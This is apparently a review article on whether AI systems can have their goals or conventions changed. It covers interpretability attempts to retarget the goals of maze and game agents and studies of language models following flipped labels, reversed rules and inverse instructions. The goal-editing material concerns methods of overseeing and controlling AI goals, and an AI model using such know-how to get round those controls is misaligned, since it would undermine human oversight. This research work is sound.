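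Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment but not on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for reaching any point in a maze, and a system can work out such estimates by ignoring some of a problem's constraints, such as the walls. He accepts that training often favours specialised systems, but argues that the most dangerous systems will be general ones. And if a model uses search to solve subproblems, its search process constantly receives new targets, so shortcuts tied to one goal would have limited use. Researchers would need to change only the overall target. The commenter who had called search inefficient agreed that a model could be built this way and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail, but still expected trained systems to rely mainly on knowledge specific to their training.

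The meta-mapping results fit Wentworth's argument about subproblems, because the meta-mapping system learned to handle goals separately from skills when its training kept changing the goal. The results also suggest that an agent trained on a single goal would be hard to retarget.

Even if the structure exists, researchers have to find it. *Searching for Search* argues that nobody has a clear enough idea of what search is, and that possible search algorithms vary much more than the usual examples suggest. Wentworth also assumes that models form concepts that match human ones closely enough to serve as targets. He concedes that researchers would probably have to build the target from the model's concepts and repeat the rewriting during training. He also concedes that his proposal does not solve the problem of choosing a good target. One commenter objects that the proposal needs excellent tools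 for reading a network, whereas some other approaches to alignment can use partial information.

### Attempts on small agents

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closest to changing a target directly. They studied a network that another team had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Using three distance measures, the researchers correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would go to the cheese.

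About halfway through the network, its activations (the numbers that its units output for a given input) form 128 grids, each roughly a map of the maze. Eleven of the grids tracked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these grids with values from another maze. At the point where the network had to choose between cheese and corner, this changed its preferred move in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

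They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a place they chose, and the network often went there. Averaged over all destinations in small mazes, the typical probability of each step along the direct route was 0.647 with this edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven grids. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, and places far from the usual path to the corner were harder to reach.

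The edit makes the network act as though the cheese were somewhere else, which is closer to changing what the agent perceives than to giving it a new goal. Nothing in the experiment made the network look for a different kind of object.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides evidence of planning in another small agent, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers could read the agent's planned moves from its activations, and editing the activations changed the plan. This supports Wentworth's first premise, at least for one small network. *Searching for Goals*, which reports a separate attempt to test Wentworth's proposal, describes the Sokoban agent's method as bidirectional search but notes that the game makes retargeting infeasible.

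The agent in *Searching for Goals* played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent had about five million weights and was trained for a billion steps. The researchers first looked for its current goal in its activations with probes, simple models trained to predict something from a network's internal numbers. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations, because the situation usually makes the sensible next goal obvious. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

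Changing the weights worked better. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps under different rewards, for example rewarding one copy only for killing cows. They transferred the weights that had changed most back to the original agent. It needed only 500 to 50,000 of these weights, at most 1% of the total, to match the fine-tuned copy at the copy's task. But the fine-tuning penalised changes to the weights, so the small number needed is partly a result of the method.

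This method still requires some retraining, because someone must first train a copy of the agent on the new reward. The transferred weights were also specific to each goal, and the researchers found no common set that they could redirect to an arbitrary new goal. They conclude that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no retargetable long-range planning. Fine-tuning for coal, for instance, may only strengthen the agent's existing tendency to gather coal when it sees some. The objection about shortcuts predicts this result for an agent with one fixed reward scheme, but the probes were linear and could have missed a goal encoded nonlinearly.

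### Language models and robots

Language models are better candidates for retargeting because their training covers a wide variety of tasks. Research surveyed in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) established that adding a single direction to a model's activations can control some high-level behaviours. Other methods can edit individual facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A commenter on Wentworth's post wondered whether something similar could work for search. *Human Interventions as Labels* finds that fact editing does not carry over to an agent's policy, which depends on the whole context rather than one stored association. In the agents it studied, changing the model's internal belief about the right course of action did not change what the model did. The paper reports a successful edit of behaviour, but presents it only as proof that such edits are possible.

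Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar gap between reading a goal and changing it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion weights, a text map and asked it to walk to a goal square. A probe could find the goal's approximate position in the model's activations. The researchers then ran the model on pairs of maps that differed in the position of the goal or the agent and required different moves, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, but this is weak evidence of control over a goal, because copying every layer at the position just before the answer, for example, comes close to copying the answer itself.

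*ManipScope* (2026) replaced a robot controller's internal representation of the near future with one taken from a run with a different target. This changed the commands to the joints, but the experiment did not establish that the robot's goal had changed. The researchers measured how far the commanded position was from each of the two targets. The replacement shifted the difference between these distances in favour of the other target by only 0.56 millimetres on average, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 1.30.

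Researchers can often read something about a goal from a network's activations, but they have rarely managed to replace the goal by editing the activations. With a language model, changing the prompt is far easier. When Arghal and colleagues swapped the start and goal positions on 300 maps, the model's performance did not change significantly, and on the smallest maps 97.3% of its moves were optimal.

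Even then, the goal in the prompt did not fully determine what the model did. On some maps, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal did not always override that association.

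## Learning a reversed mapping from examples in the prompt

A user can also change a language model's convention by putting examples of the new one in the prompt, without describing the change. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews, labels every favourable one "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive", and ends with an unlabelled review. A person who noticed the pattern could continue it, and researchers use this flipped-label test to find out whether a model does the same.

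The model might ignore the examples and label the new review as usual, answer roughly at random, or reverse its answer. If the experimenters score answers against the usual labels, a model that is normally right 90% of the time gets 90% by ignoring the examples, 50% by guessing and 10% by reversing every answer. Some experimenters reverse the labels of the test reviews too, in which case a high score means the model reversed its answers.

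A score of 50% can also come from a model that reverses half of its answers. Let a be its accuracy after normal examples and b its accuracy after flipped ones, both scored against the usual labels. If the model is equally likely to reverse its right and wrong answers, the share it reverses is

r = (a − b) / (2a − 1)

### How many flipped examples should be enough

A learner that already expects a possible swap of two labels needs only one example to detect it. A language model has more reason for doubt, because "positive" almost always meant positive in its training text. Suppose that it gives reversed labels a prior probability of 0.001, and that people who label reviews make mistakes 10% of the time. A flipped example then has a probability of 0.9 if the labels are reversed and 0.1 if they are not, so each one multiplies the odds of a reversal by 9. After k flipped examples, the odds are

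(0.001 / 0.999) × 9^k

The probability of a reversal rises from 0.1% to 0.9% after one example, 7.5% after two, 42% after three and 87% after four, so an ideal reader switches after four examples. With a prior of one in a million, it would switch after seven. Noisier labels delay the switch more than this lower prior does. If labels are wrong 30% of the time, each flipped example multiplies the odds by only 7/3, and a reader with the original 0.1% prior needs nine examples.

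A normally labelled example divides the odds that the mapping is reversed by 9, so only the difference between the numbers of flipped and normal examples matters. With 32 examples, an ideal reader would reverse the usual labels only if at least 18 were flipped.

Guessing can also be reasonable for a while. Suppose the reader starts with a 1% probability that the labels are random. After four flipped examples, the labels are about 45% likely to be random and 48% likely to be reversed, so the reader should have little confidence in either answer. After eight, the probability of a reversal is about 92%. Such doubt could explain chance-level answers after a few flipped examples, but not after dozens.

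### Model size and instruction tuning

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran the best-known version of the test in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They used six tasks with two labels each, including judging sentiment and detecting hate speech. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and they flipped the labels on a growing proportion of these examples. They scored the answers against the usual labels.

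When every example in the prompt had a flipped label, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the formula above, the model reversed about 84% of its answers. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly stayed at or above 50%, and the researchers concluded that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges as models get larger.

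The researchers count the biggest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion weights, as small because its accuracy fell only to chance. This makes their conclusion about model size partly circular. Comparing the PaLM models with one another is fairer because they had the same training data and differ only in size. GPT-3's result is also hard to explain by a strong prior alone. By the calculation above, 32 flipped examples multiply the odds of a reversal by about 10³⁰, so a model still at chance after that must be treating the examples as much weaker evidence, or failing to combine them.

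A second experiment removed the conflict by replacing the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". The large models lost little accuracy, but the small ones lost a lot. Small models therefore had trouble learning a mapping from examples even when the labels had no conflicting meaning to override. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest PaLM model did better than chance.

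Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, had opposite effects in the two experiments. It improved the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with unrelated labels by 9.6 points. But with flipped labels, none of the instruction-tuned PaLM models fell below chance, even when every example was flipped. This is probably because the tuning data always used labels with their ordinary meanings, which would strengthen the models' tendency to rely on those meanings. But instruction tuning does not always remove the ability to follow flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 belongs to a family of models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

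### Training with arbitrary labels

If models rely on the usual meanings of labels because those meanings never changed in training, varying the labels during training should help them learn a reversed mapping. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned PaLM models on 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The labels came from a pool of about 30,000, so the model had to infer what each one meant from the examples in the prompt. None of the training prompts contained flipped labels.

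The researchers then gave the models flipped-label prompts with four examples per label. This time they also reversed the test labels, so a score above 50% indicates that a model followed the reversed mapping. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept giving the usual answers. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points for the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 for the 62-billion model and 34.0 for the 540-billion model.

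These large gains brought the average only to about chance. The symbol-tuned models clearly reversed their answers on some datasets, but across all of them they did not do significantly better than guessing. The training seems to have weakened the old meanings more than it taught the models to adopt the opposite ones. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary prompts with instructions and meaningful labels from 63.9% to 57.6%, though the larger models improved slightly.

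### Can small models flip their labels?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) claims that small models can't flip their labels at all. The study tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight tasks, using up to eight examples per prompt. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

The study defines the override rate as the probability that an answer matches both the true label and the label implied by the flipped examples. This rate would be zero for any model, because no answer can match both. For a favourable review, the true label is "positive" and the flipped label is "negative". A model that reversed every answer would therefore score zero, as would one that ignored the examples. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, because the study changed every label to a different one.

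The study's ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the usual labels on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Model | 8 normal examples | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
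| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The base Llama model reversed about 65% of its answers after eight flipped examples, whereas Gemma-3-4B reversed about 11%. Most of the other models were near chance. The study used at most eight examples, and every model's accuracy was still falling between four and eight, so the results don't show what these models would do with 32, the number used in the earlier test of GPT-3 and PaLM.

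None of the models matched the ideal reader in the worked case, who would have switched after four examples. To be undecided after eight, that reader would need a prior of about one in 43 million, or would have to multiply the odds by about 2.4 for each flipped example instead of 9. The decline was also gradual, whereas the ideal reader switches abruptly. But each test sentence had its own random set of examples, so averaging could make abrupt switches in individual prompts look gradual.

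The prompts also gave the models a good reason not to switch. Every prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, followed by examples that contradicted it. A model that took the instruction literally and treated the examples as mistakes would count as failing to override its prior.

Not every score below 50% in the study indicates reversal. On one paraphrase task, Llama-3.2-3B scored 34.8% with flipped examples, but it also scored below 50% with normal ones (42.9%). The claim is more plausible for tasks with more than two labels. When Krishna Kumar shifted the four topic labels for news articles round by one place, the examples disrupted the usual answers of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B without teaching it the new rule. It gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted topic 20.8%, less than the 25% expected from guessing.

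Other recent results are mixed. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested seven models with between 1 and 1.5 billion weights and found that all of them benefited from consistently flipped examples. But they compared against prompts with no examples, where a model gives the usual answers and so does badly on reversed test labels. A model that improved only to chance would still show a benefit, so the result does not establish that the models learned the reversed mapping. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that on a task with swapped yes/no answers, judging whether a series of steps leads back to the start, prompting alone did very badly and fine-tuning did much better.

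### Repeating an answer that has stopped being right

Examples can also influence a model too much. Infants of about 8 to 12 months who have repeatedly found a toy under box A often keep looking there after watching someone hide it under box B, which psychologists call the A-not-B error. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, adapted the test for language models, using two-option multiple-choice questions. The right answer was A in every example and B in the final question. The table gives accuracy on the final question, in percent, first after 25 ordinary examples and then after 25 all-A examples.

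| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Cause and effect | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70b | 28 → 24 | 92 → 90 | 86 → 78 | 100 → 100 |
| Llama3-8b | 36 → 6 | 92 → 62 | 50 → 28 | 96 → 90 |
| Qwen1.5-72b | 50 → 28 | 94 → 92 | 82 → 82 | 92 → 94 |
| Qwen1.5-7b | 86 → 92 | 98 → 96 | 98 → 96 | 96 → 94 |

The paper's headline figure, a relative drop of 83.3%, is Llama3-8b's fall in arithmetic accuracy from 36% to 6%, or 30 percentage points. The starting score was worse than guessing, so the model did not know most of these answers. Its fall from 92% to 62% on common-sense questions is better evidence, because it usually answered those correctly without the pattern. The smaller Qwen model improved in arithmetic, which Han and colleagues attribute to a bias between the letters A and B. When they replaced the letters with C and D or with E and F, its accuracy fell.

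These may not all be errors of reasoning. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.001 that the answer is always A. Each further A doubles the odds of that pattern relative to a random order, so ten bring the odds to about even, and 25 multiply the original odds by about 34 million. After 25, a reader who was otherwise 92% sure that the last answer was B should still choose A. Someone who wants correct answers would prefer the model to judge each question separately, but following the pattern is reasonable for a system that predicts how a text continues.

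Han and colleagues also tested four mathematics students, two with each kind of prompt, and found a difference of at most 2%, but four people are too few for a reliable comparison. With 25 examples, asking Llama3-8b to explain its reasoning raised its arithmetic accuracy from 6% to 18%, but it scored 48% when it explained its reasoning with no examples.

In this test, the small Llama model followed the examples more than the large one did, whereas small models tended to follow them less in the flipped-label test. This suggests that small models do not simply ignore their prompts. Repeating a letter may be easier for them than learning that a familiar word now has the opposite meaning.

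### Reversals during a session

In both tests so far, the prompt is complete before the model answers. A reversal can also come partway through a series of choices, when the prompt already contains a lot of evidence for the old rule. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) notes that earlier information interferes with retrieving later updates much more in language models than in people.

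*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. In each round, the model chose between two options. For the first 50 rounds, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the probabilities swapped without warning. After every choice, the experimenters added it and its result to the prompt.

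An ideal player who knew these probabilities would notice a swap quickly. Each time the previously better option fails to pay, it multiplies the odds that a swap has happened by 4, and each payout divides them by 4. If the player gives a swap a probability of 1% just before it happens, they need to see four more failures than payouts to conclude that a swap is more likely than not. After a swap, that takes about seven rounds on average.

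Over 32 runs, Centaur shifted only weakly towards the better option. In some runs it settled on the first option early and never left it, and in others it seemed to switch at random. The ordinary Llama 3.1 70B reversed more clearly, although Centaur was better at predicting the next choice when it saw someone else's earlier choices. Training to predict choices may have caused Centaur's weak shift. People usually repeat their previous choice, so a model can predict them fairly well by expecting a repeat. When such a model plays by itself, it can repeat its own choice indefinitely. Namazova and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple repetition model, but do not establish that it happens inside Centaur.

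In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether people and language models can reverse a whole set of learned answers after a single mistake. Both learned whether to respond "left" or "right" to each of four invented words, such as "baf" and "zir". At unannounced points, all four correct responses reversed. A learner that recognises the reversal can correct the other three answers after one error, whereas one that treats each word separately has to get each one wrong before correcting it.

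Some models did this, including open models and a group of commercial models that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did it in a smaller share of sessions than people did, and among the open models the share rose with model size. In successful sessions, the models' accuracy rose from almost zero on the first trial after a reversal to about 80% on the next. That rise is partly due to how the researchers selected the sessions, because they counted a session as successful if accuracy on the second trial was above chance. The share of successful sessions is the better measure, but for the commercial models it is based on only 27 sessions. In a further experiment, training a model to represent the current rule separately from the words made successful sessions 2.7 times as common.

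No published flipped-label tests appear to cover the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Zeng and Wang had their models respond directly, and one was explicitly a non-reasoning version. A reasoning model could in principle detect the flipped labels, write out the new rule and apply it. Asking Llama3-8b to explain itself produced only a small improvement, but that is weak evidence about models trained to reason.

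The most recent evidence comes from *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026), which gave four agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools. Only one group worked reliably at any time, and the working group changed without warning during a session, so the agents could learn of a change only from failed calls. After one such change, the agents made 52% to 82% of their calls to the right group if it had also worked earlier in the session, but only 17% to 40% if it had never worked before. This resembles savings, except that the record of earlier success is in the prompt instead of the weights.

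After the earlier group became the right one again, only 52% of GPT-5.5's calls went to it, but the agent completed every task in that period because it called other groups as well. Trying several tools at once is a sensible response to uncertainty when failed calls do little harm. Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. On a scale where 1 means that every call after every change went to the right group, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two agents, which used MiMo-v2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved.

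## Following instructions that contradict habit, or finding the rules without any

A user can state a new convention instead of giving examples of it. The model then doesn't have to discover the rule, but it can still fail to follow it. Suppose a user asks a model to add the base-9 numbers 27 and 62. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column that reaches nine carries one to the next. Seven plus two is nine, so we write 0 and carry one. Two plus six plus the carried one is nine again, so the answer is 100.

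A model that answers 89 has added in base 10. It may not understand base 9, or it may understand it but still add in the usual way. A model that answers 90 seems to have carried correctly in the last column and then gone back to base 10 in the next. A model that answers 110 has probably applied the rule but made an error. Explaining the rule again might help a model that misunderstood it, but would do little for one that understood it and went back to base 10.

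A control question can help rule out misunderstanding. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20. If a model answers this correctly but can't add 27 and 62 in base 9, it has interpreted the base at least roughly correctly, and the failure must have another cause.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, used control questions like this one to test GPT-4 and three other models. They created "counterfactual tasks" by changing a rule in each of 11 tasks and stating the change in the prompt. The models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent when the prompt told it to think step by step.

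| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out what a program does, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Place three objects on a map, with north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
| The same, with east and west swapped | 98.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 |
| The same, with the map turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
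| Judge whether a conclusion follows, from premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

Misunderstanding explains little of GPT-4's failure on these tasks, but more of the weaker models' failures. The version of Claude available at the time scored 0.9% on base-9 addition, but it also got only 47.5% of the control questions right.

The map results are the clearest sign of reversion. GPT-4 always identified the new directions correctly, and placing the objects with them required no more work than usual. Yet when the map was rotated, it placed all three objects correctly only 9% of the time. Swapping north and south lowered accuracy much less, possibly because the vertical axis already points down in some plotting software. Similarly, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

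With addition problems, reversion is harder to distinguish from an inability to do the sum. A single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%. One example can hardly teach a model to add in a new base, so GPT-4 must already have been able to do it but often failed to. In base 9, however, one example raised accuracy only to 48.1%, and 16 examples raised it to 88.4%, by which point the gains were levelling off. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered accuracy considerably. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because those bases use letters as digits.

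Results on longer sums also suggest that GPT-4 made errors in individual columns, rather than picking one base at the start of each sum and keeping to it. Its base-9 accuracy fell from 38.6% with two digits to 32.2% with three and 14.6% with four, which is roughly how a model would score if it got each column right between 62% and 69% of the time. If GPT-4 had kept to one base throughout each sum, the number of digits should have mattered much less, since its base-10 accuracy was still 83.4% with four digits.

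The model that did best under the usual rules was not always the most adaptable. PaLM-2 placed the objects correctly 84% of the time on a normal map and 91% on one rotated 180 degrees. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen different conventions in training, or that larger models may rely more on their training text when a task contradicts it.

They conclude that the models had some general ability on most of the tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. They did not test people but expect that people would manage the changed tasks given enough time. They acknowledge that some changes may make a task harder for reasons unrelated to habit. For example, a musician asked for a note of a familiar tune in a new key may first recall the note in the old key and then convert it.

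### Failures that came from counting

Other researchers used the same approach to question whether language models can reason by analogy. They gave GPT-4 puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet, such as one that begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", the last letter has moved forward one place, so "b f z t" should change to "b f z n". A model using the ordinary alphabet would answer "b f z u". One that made an error in following the shuffled order might answer "b f z j".

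GPT-4 did badly on these puzzles, and two groups of critics took this as evidence that its success on ordinary ones came from similar material in its training data. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the puzzles also require counting along a list, which language models were known to do poorly. They gave the puzzles to about 200 people and to two versions of GPT-4, one of which could write and run code. The version with code did about as well as the people, while the other did significantly worse. Without being told to use code for counting, the first version typically wrote short programs to look up the letters' positions, then worked out the analogy itself.

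However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of running code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length and usually did, so some of the improvement may have come from written reasoning. When the version with code refused to answer, they asked again until it did. They also tested it on only 120 puzzles, compared with 600 for the other version, so they could have missed a modest remaining gap between the model and people.

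Even so, the reply shows that a low score on a changed task doesn't have to mean that the model reverted to the usual rule. It may be using the new rule but failing at a step that the usual version of the task doesn't need. The reply concerned letter puzzles and did not address the results of Wu and colleagues. Code would also make base-9 addition easy, but difficulty with counting is a poor explanation for the map results, which involved almost no counting.

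### Small models told to give a different answer

An instruction to give a wrong answer is a purer test of habit, because it requires almost no extra skill. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights the same questions under two instructions. One asked for the usual answer. The other asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Their failure rate is

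(questions answered correctly under both instructions) / (questions answered correctly under the usual instruction)

The table shows failure rates in percent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. A model that always follows the unusual instruction scores 0%, and one that ignores it scores close to 100%. With four options, random guessing gives 25%.

| Task | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
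|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option, questions about a passage | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Wrong option, school science | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Opposite sentiment, social media posts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Opposite sentiment, financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Twice the answer, MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The unusual instruction made almost no difference to the smallest model, which answered 70.2% of the questions about passages correctly when asked to and 69.0% when asked to get them wrong. It is implausible that the model couldn't give wrong answers, because any of the other three letters would have been wrong. Either it did not understand the instruction or it reverted to habit, much as Lampinen and McClelland's agent kept collecting red objects after a description had made blue the good colour. Farajidizaji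 and Raina had no control question that could distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also switched off written reasoning, and for the multiple-choice and sentiment questions they read the answer from the first token, so a model could not write down the right option before choosing another. The model with 27 billion weights still reversed its sentiment labels almost every time. In the tests described earlier, most of the smaller models that saw reversed labels only as examples ended up near chance.

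In between, the wording mattered a great deal. The 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate on financial news had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings of the same instruction, so it must have followed some of them far more often than others.

The results for doubled answers are less reliable. The failure rate counts only repeats of the original answer, so a model that gave some other wrong number would appear to have complied. The smallest model also solved only about 9% of the 180 MultiArith problems under the usual instruction, so its failure rate is based on about 16 problems. The rise from 5.2% to 17.7% between the two largest models rests on more problems, since they solved 78% and 97% of them. This rise suggests that larger models don't always follow instructions better, even within one family.

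### Larger models and written reasoning

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. They looked for habits that fine-tuning data tend to teach, then wrote questions that go against those habits. Some ask for code without comments, or for ten pieces of advice with no lists or separate paragraphs. Others ask for a fixed number of spelling mistakes. One asks the model to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right.

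The table gives some of the English scores in percent. The last column covers flawed questions. In one, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their total for 20 days from 1516, 1517, 1518 and 1519. The correct total is 1520, and a good reply would point out that it is not among the options.

| Model | All eight types | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
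|---|---|---|---|
| o3-high | 75.7 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5-high | 73.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude-4-Opus, thinking | 67.2 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 54.2 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct | 40.3 | 21.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 17.8 |

Models that reasoned in writing before they answered usually did better overall. The researchers suggest that thinking lets a model reconsider its first response. Results from the two Qwen models support this for deliberately wrong answers but not for flawed questions, where the thinking version did far worse. Flawed questions are a different kind of problem, because the model has to notice for itself that something is wrong. The television question, for example, contains no instruction to depart from usual behaviour.

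The averages in *Inverse IFEval* therefore mix different abilities, and they can depend on the language. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.4% in English and 94.6% in Chinese on translated versions of the same questions. If the model were simply unable to suppress right answers, it should have struggled in both languages.

In *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026), models had to apply a changed rule to a simple story. Each prompt described a football shootout in which two teams took five shots each, and the model had to say who won. In one version, a team scored by missing the net. Each shot was equally likely to hit or miss, so a model that ignored the change would have been right only when the match was a draw, about 25% of the time.

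Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Nemotron, scored 100% under every set of rules. The other models fell into two groups. In one, the average score dropped from 98.8% under normal scoring to 95.6% when misses counted. In the other, it dropped from 93.7% to 84.6%. Gemma-2-27B did worst, falling from 81% to 48%.

Another version kept normal scoring but made the team with the lowest score win. Because both teams take the same number of shots, the team with the fewest hits also has the most misses, so the correct winner is the same as in the version that counts misses. The expensive group scored 91.0% when the lowest score won and 84.6% when misses counted, while GPT-4.1-mini did better when misses counted, scoring 100% compared with 78%. How well a model follows the same reversal can therefore depend on which part of the game the prompt changes.

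Every group of models did worse when Albright and colleagues put three solved matches in the prompt. The reasoning models' score when misses counted fell from 100% to 91.0%. The researchers drew the matches for this test from those that models had found harder, which probably explains part of the decline. But this can't easily explain the reasoning models' errors, because those models had made none on the full range of matches. The researchers don't know the cause, and they caution that the errors could be due to chance and do not establish a bias towards real-world rules. They also found that models tended to be less certain when they were wrong.

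### How often current models fall back on their own format

A general list of unusual instructions can miss the habits of a particular model. A ban on bullet points tests habit only if the model would otherwise have used them. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded how each model answered 910 questions with no format specified. It then added three formatting requirements at a time, producing 5,000 instructions, and noted which requirements contradicted the model's earlier answer.

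The test covered ten models, including several released in 2026, all with reasoning switched on. The table gives some of the results in percent. The first column of scores is the share of instructions for which the model met all three requirements. The other two columns count only requirements that go against the model's habit, singly or in sets of three. To succeed, the model has to meet each requirement in every instruction about the same question that includes it.

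| Model | All three requirements met | One habit overridden every time | Three habits overridden every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 78.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 30.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.8 | 62.0 | 20.6 |

Even the best models fail about half the time when they have three habits to override, mostly because a response passes only if it meets every requirement. A model that meets each requirement 84% of the time will meet two together about 71% of the time and three about 59% of the time. Scores are also lower because the researchers removed the instructions that models followed most easily.

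A further experiment with Qwen3.6-27B gives a better estimate of the effect of habit. When the model had to meet three requirements in one answer, it met 84.1% of those that went against its habit and 87.3% of those that agreed with it. When it met each requirement in a separate answer, the figures were 86.8% and 91.3%. Going against habit therefore lowered the model's success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of its failures had other causes, since it also broke about one in eight requirements that agreed with its habit when it had to meet three at once.

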